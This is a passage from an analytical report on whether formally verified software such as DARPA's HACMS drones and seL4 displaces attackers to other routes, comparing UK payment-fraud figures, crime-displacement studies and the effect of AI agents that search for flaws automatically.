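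Cofer and colleagues' statement that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft is therefore true only if "vulnerability" means a coding error. Geofencing was one of the functions that the defenders had rebuilt and verified. For a pilot, leaving the permitted area is probably just as serious when something other than a coding error causes it. DARPA's claim that nobody has ever hacked the system needs the same qualification.

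DARPA later let anyone attack the quadcopter at the 2021 DEF CON hacking convention. No one succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, although the camera software was still open to attack. This open challenge is weaker evidence than the six-week tests, because nobody can tell how many skilled people seriously tried. DARPA had also disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, for safety.

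With memory errors gone and isolation holding, the Red Team found weaknesses in specifications, communications and the use of tools, as one would expect if attackers had been displaced. But the rules excluded several other routes an attacker might have chosen next, including physical tampering and hardware attacks. The defenders also set aside radio jamming and the theft of an authorised operator's identity, because they saw no straightforward way to prevent either. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the quadcopter's verified autopilot would still obey a harmful command if it was well-formed.

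The exercises could not show whether attackers would give up or choose another victim, because the Red Team was under contract to attack these vehicles. The team failed for six weeks, but a criminal might have stopped after one week or attacked an ordinary drone instead.

### Few deployments, few attacks

Outside such exercises, almost all the attacks in earlier sections were demonstrations by researchers. Relatively few verified systems are in use. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* reports, for example, that the HACMS autopilot has not been widely adopted. The shortage of attacks by criminals and states therefore does not show that they have tried to attack verified systems and failed.

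seL4 has spread further. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with it since 2016 and has built products based on it, according to the seL4 Summit abstracts for 2026. But the industrial company ABB was still evaluating seL4 for its protection and control systems, and the abstracts describe its use on large servers as underexplored. By comparison, they report that QNX, a commercial microkernel without seL4's proofs, is in more than 275 million cars.

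A small number of systems can go without an attack by chance. Suppose 1,000 verified systems run for a year and nobody breaks into any of them. If each had a probability p of a successful attack, and the attacks were independent, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

For p = 0.3%, the chance of a clean year is about 5%, so a clean year is compatible with an annual risk of almost 0.3% per system. If the risk for comparable ordinary systems were 0.1%, they would have a 37% chance of a clean year, and the record could not show that the verified systems were safer.

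The record may also be incomplete, because some attacks leave no trace and the operators of military systems have good reason not to publish successful attacks on them. Some attackers may avoid verified systems because other systems are easier to attack, in which case a lack of recorded attacks would mean that attacks had moved to those other systems.

### Chip and PIN

There are much better counts of payment fraud, because banks record their losses. In the mid-2000s, UK banks replaced signatures with a chip on the card and a PIN. Böhme and Moore report that fraud in shops then declined, but criminals kept copying UK cards and used the copies at foreign cash machines that did not check the chip. They also report that fraud using card details without the card, such as in online purchases, rose far above the banks' forecasts.

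Böhme and Moore give the direction of these changes but no totals, so their account shows that fraud moved but not how much of it stopped. Later figures show that card fraud continued. In text reposted by nocash.ro, the banking association UK Finance says card-fraud losses peaked in 2018. In 2025 losses were 11% below that peak, but the number of cases was 44% higher than in 2018. The average loss per case had fallen by about 38% (0.89/1.44 ≈ 0.62). UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so one victim can be counted as several cases.

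Banks added more checks to online payments, such as one-time passcodes. The consumer group Which? says the checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly, and that remote-purchase cases reached a record 3.2 million in 2025. UK Finance reports that criminals now trick customers into giving up the passcodes.

Other criminals persuade victims to make the payment themselves, which banks call authorised push payment fraud. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that 2025 losses from this type of fraud were the highest since 2021.

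| UK payment fraud | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payments | £703.4 million | −5% |
| of which remote purchases by card | £423.5 million | +3% |
| Payments authorised by the victim | £576.4 million | +19% |
| Total | £1.28 billion | +4% |

By these percentages, losses on unauthorised payments fell by about £37 million, while losses on payments that victims authorised rose by about £92 million. Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) interprets the figures as a shift from technical attacks to deception. That is plausible, but scams might have increased even if card security had stayed the same, and the country has no comparison group without the new checks. People also buy far more online than they did in the mid-2000s, so fraud could have fallen as a share of spending while the number of cases rose.

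Chip and PIN probably also made displacement easier than a software proof would. A criminal who had copied a card could use the same stolen data abroad, where the magnetic stripe still worked. An attacker with an exploit for a kernel bug can't reuse it as a timing attack, and may have to learn a different technique. The exploit would still work on other systems with the same bug, though, so chip and PIN is a better comparison for attackers who change targets than for those who change methods.

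### Crime-prevention studies

Research on ordinary crime gives a more encouraging picture. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder or riskier. Many evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results of all 572 checks:

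| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Overall, benefits spread (diffusion) about as often as crime moved (displacement), but diffusion was more common than displacement only for place. The other four rows together contain 300 checks, with displacement in 84 (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). The rows for method and target, which matter most for verified software, are less favourable than the overall figures.

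Findings about changes of method are based on fewer and weaker studies, since most evaluations were not designed to detect such changes. In 13 of the 102 evaluations, the data allowed an estimate of the net effect. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved, but that estimate covers only movement to nearby places.

After one burglary prevention scheme blocked access to the backs of houses, burglars began to enter more often through the front, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. The scheme resembles a proof that closes the easiest route into a system and leaves a harder one open. The change of method did not appear immediately, so a short evaluation could have missed it.

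Many offenders don't look for an alternative. In interviews, only 43% of burglars said they would seek another opportunity if something prevented them from committing a burglary. Stricter identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no increase in other crimes that offenders were likely to switch to.

Diffusion can happen because offenders overestimate how far a new defence extends, or because the remaining crimes no longer seem worth the effort. Verified isolation could have the second effect. In DARPA's DEF CON video, attackers broke into an ordinary quadcopter's camera, overwrote the aircraft's encryption keys and flew it away. Verification did not protect the camera software on the HACMS quadcopter, but breaking into it no longer gave access to the flight controls, so a thief who wanted the aircraft would have less reason to attack the camera. This is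 plausible, but nobody measured whether thieves lost interest.

The evaluations may also underestimate displacement. An offender who moved to another police district, or from burglary to internet fraud, might not appear in the local figures.

### Enforcement against computer crime

Moving to another place is much easier online. Economists examined this by adapting the event study, a method from finance that measures how an event changes a series of numbers over time. They compared the number of computer attacks after law-enforcement actions with the number they would have predicted without those actions. They found only limited evidence that a country's enforcement deters attacks within that country, but compelling evidence that enforcement in the United States substantially increased attacks from other countries. The second result held when they changed the length of the period they examined.

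The same attackers may have stayed where they were and sent their attacks through computers they controlled in other countries, which can make the attacks appear to come from those countries. Alternatively, attackers elsewhere may have taken over opportunities that Americans had abandoned.

This displacement doesn't carry over directly to verified software. Prosecution makes attacks riskier for people within a country's reach but leaves the targets as weak as before, whereas a proof removes a flaw for attackers everywhere, so moving abroad doesn't help them. Still, the finding is a reason to be wary of applying Guerette and Bowers's results on movement between places to computer attacks, because distance protects physical targets far better than it protects computers.

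### Attackers who search automatically

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes displacement to offenders' motivation, their familiarity with other places and methods, and the opportunities available. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to switch than casual offenders. Crime often doesn't move, mostly because offenders have limited knowledge and time. They have to find new targets and learn new skills, and some give up before they succeed.

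Automation weakened these limits before AI agents could search for flaws. Fisher and colleagues describe exploit kits, which criminals sell to people who can't find flaws themselves. Phoenix, a kit from 2010, combined attacks on ten vulnerabilities. A buyer whose first attack failed could try the other nine without learning anything new.

AI agents weaken the limits further because they can try several routes at once. In the lean-zip test, the agent searched several parts of the program at the same time, so it could find the bugs elsewhere without first giving up on the verified code. An automated attacker that fails against verified code may therefore already have found another way in.

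Diffusion through uncertainty should weaken too. Burglars may avoid a whole neighbourhood because they don't know which houses have new locks, but an attacker who can easily test every system doesn't have to guess which ones have a particular flaw. Benefits that come from reducing the attacker's reward should last longer, because faster searching doesn't make an isolated camera application any more useful for taking over an aircraft.

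The finding from crime studies most likely to apply here is that displacement is usually partial, meaning some crime moves elsewhere and the rest stops. How much moves depends on how much harder the alternatives are, and AI makes some alternatives easier by much more than others. We can't estimate from these studies how often attackers with AI would switch, because the studies mostly concern people who had to search for alternatives themselves.

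DARPA's current work could provide better evidence. The *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months that apply formal methods to military systems already in use. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the first Air Force system is the MQ-9 Reaper drone. DARPA also plans to fund smaller 18-month projects, with a Red Team assessment before and after the formal methods are applied. According to MeriTalk, these paired assessments are meant to measure how much resilience improves.

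The Red Team's tools may improve a lot in 18 months, which would make the verified system look worse than it is. The team could correct for this by attacking an unmodified copy again at the end. To measure displacement as well, DARPA could give the attackers a fixed budget and a choice of targets, let them stop when they no longer expected to profit, and record every route they tried.
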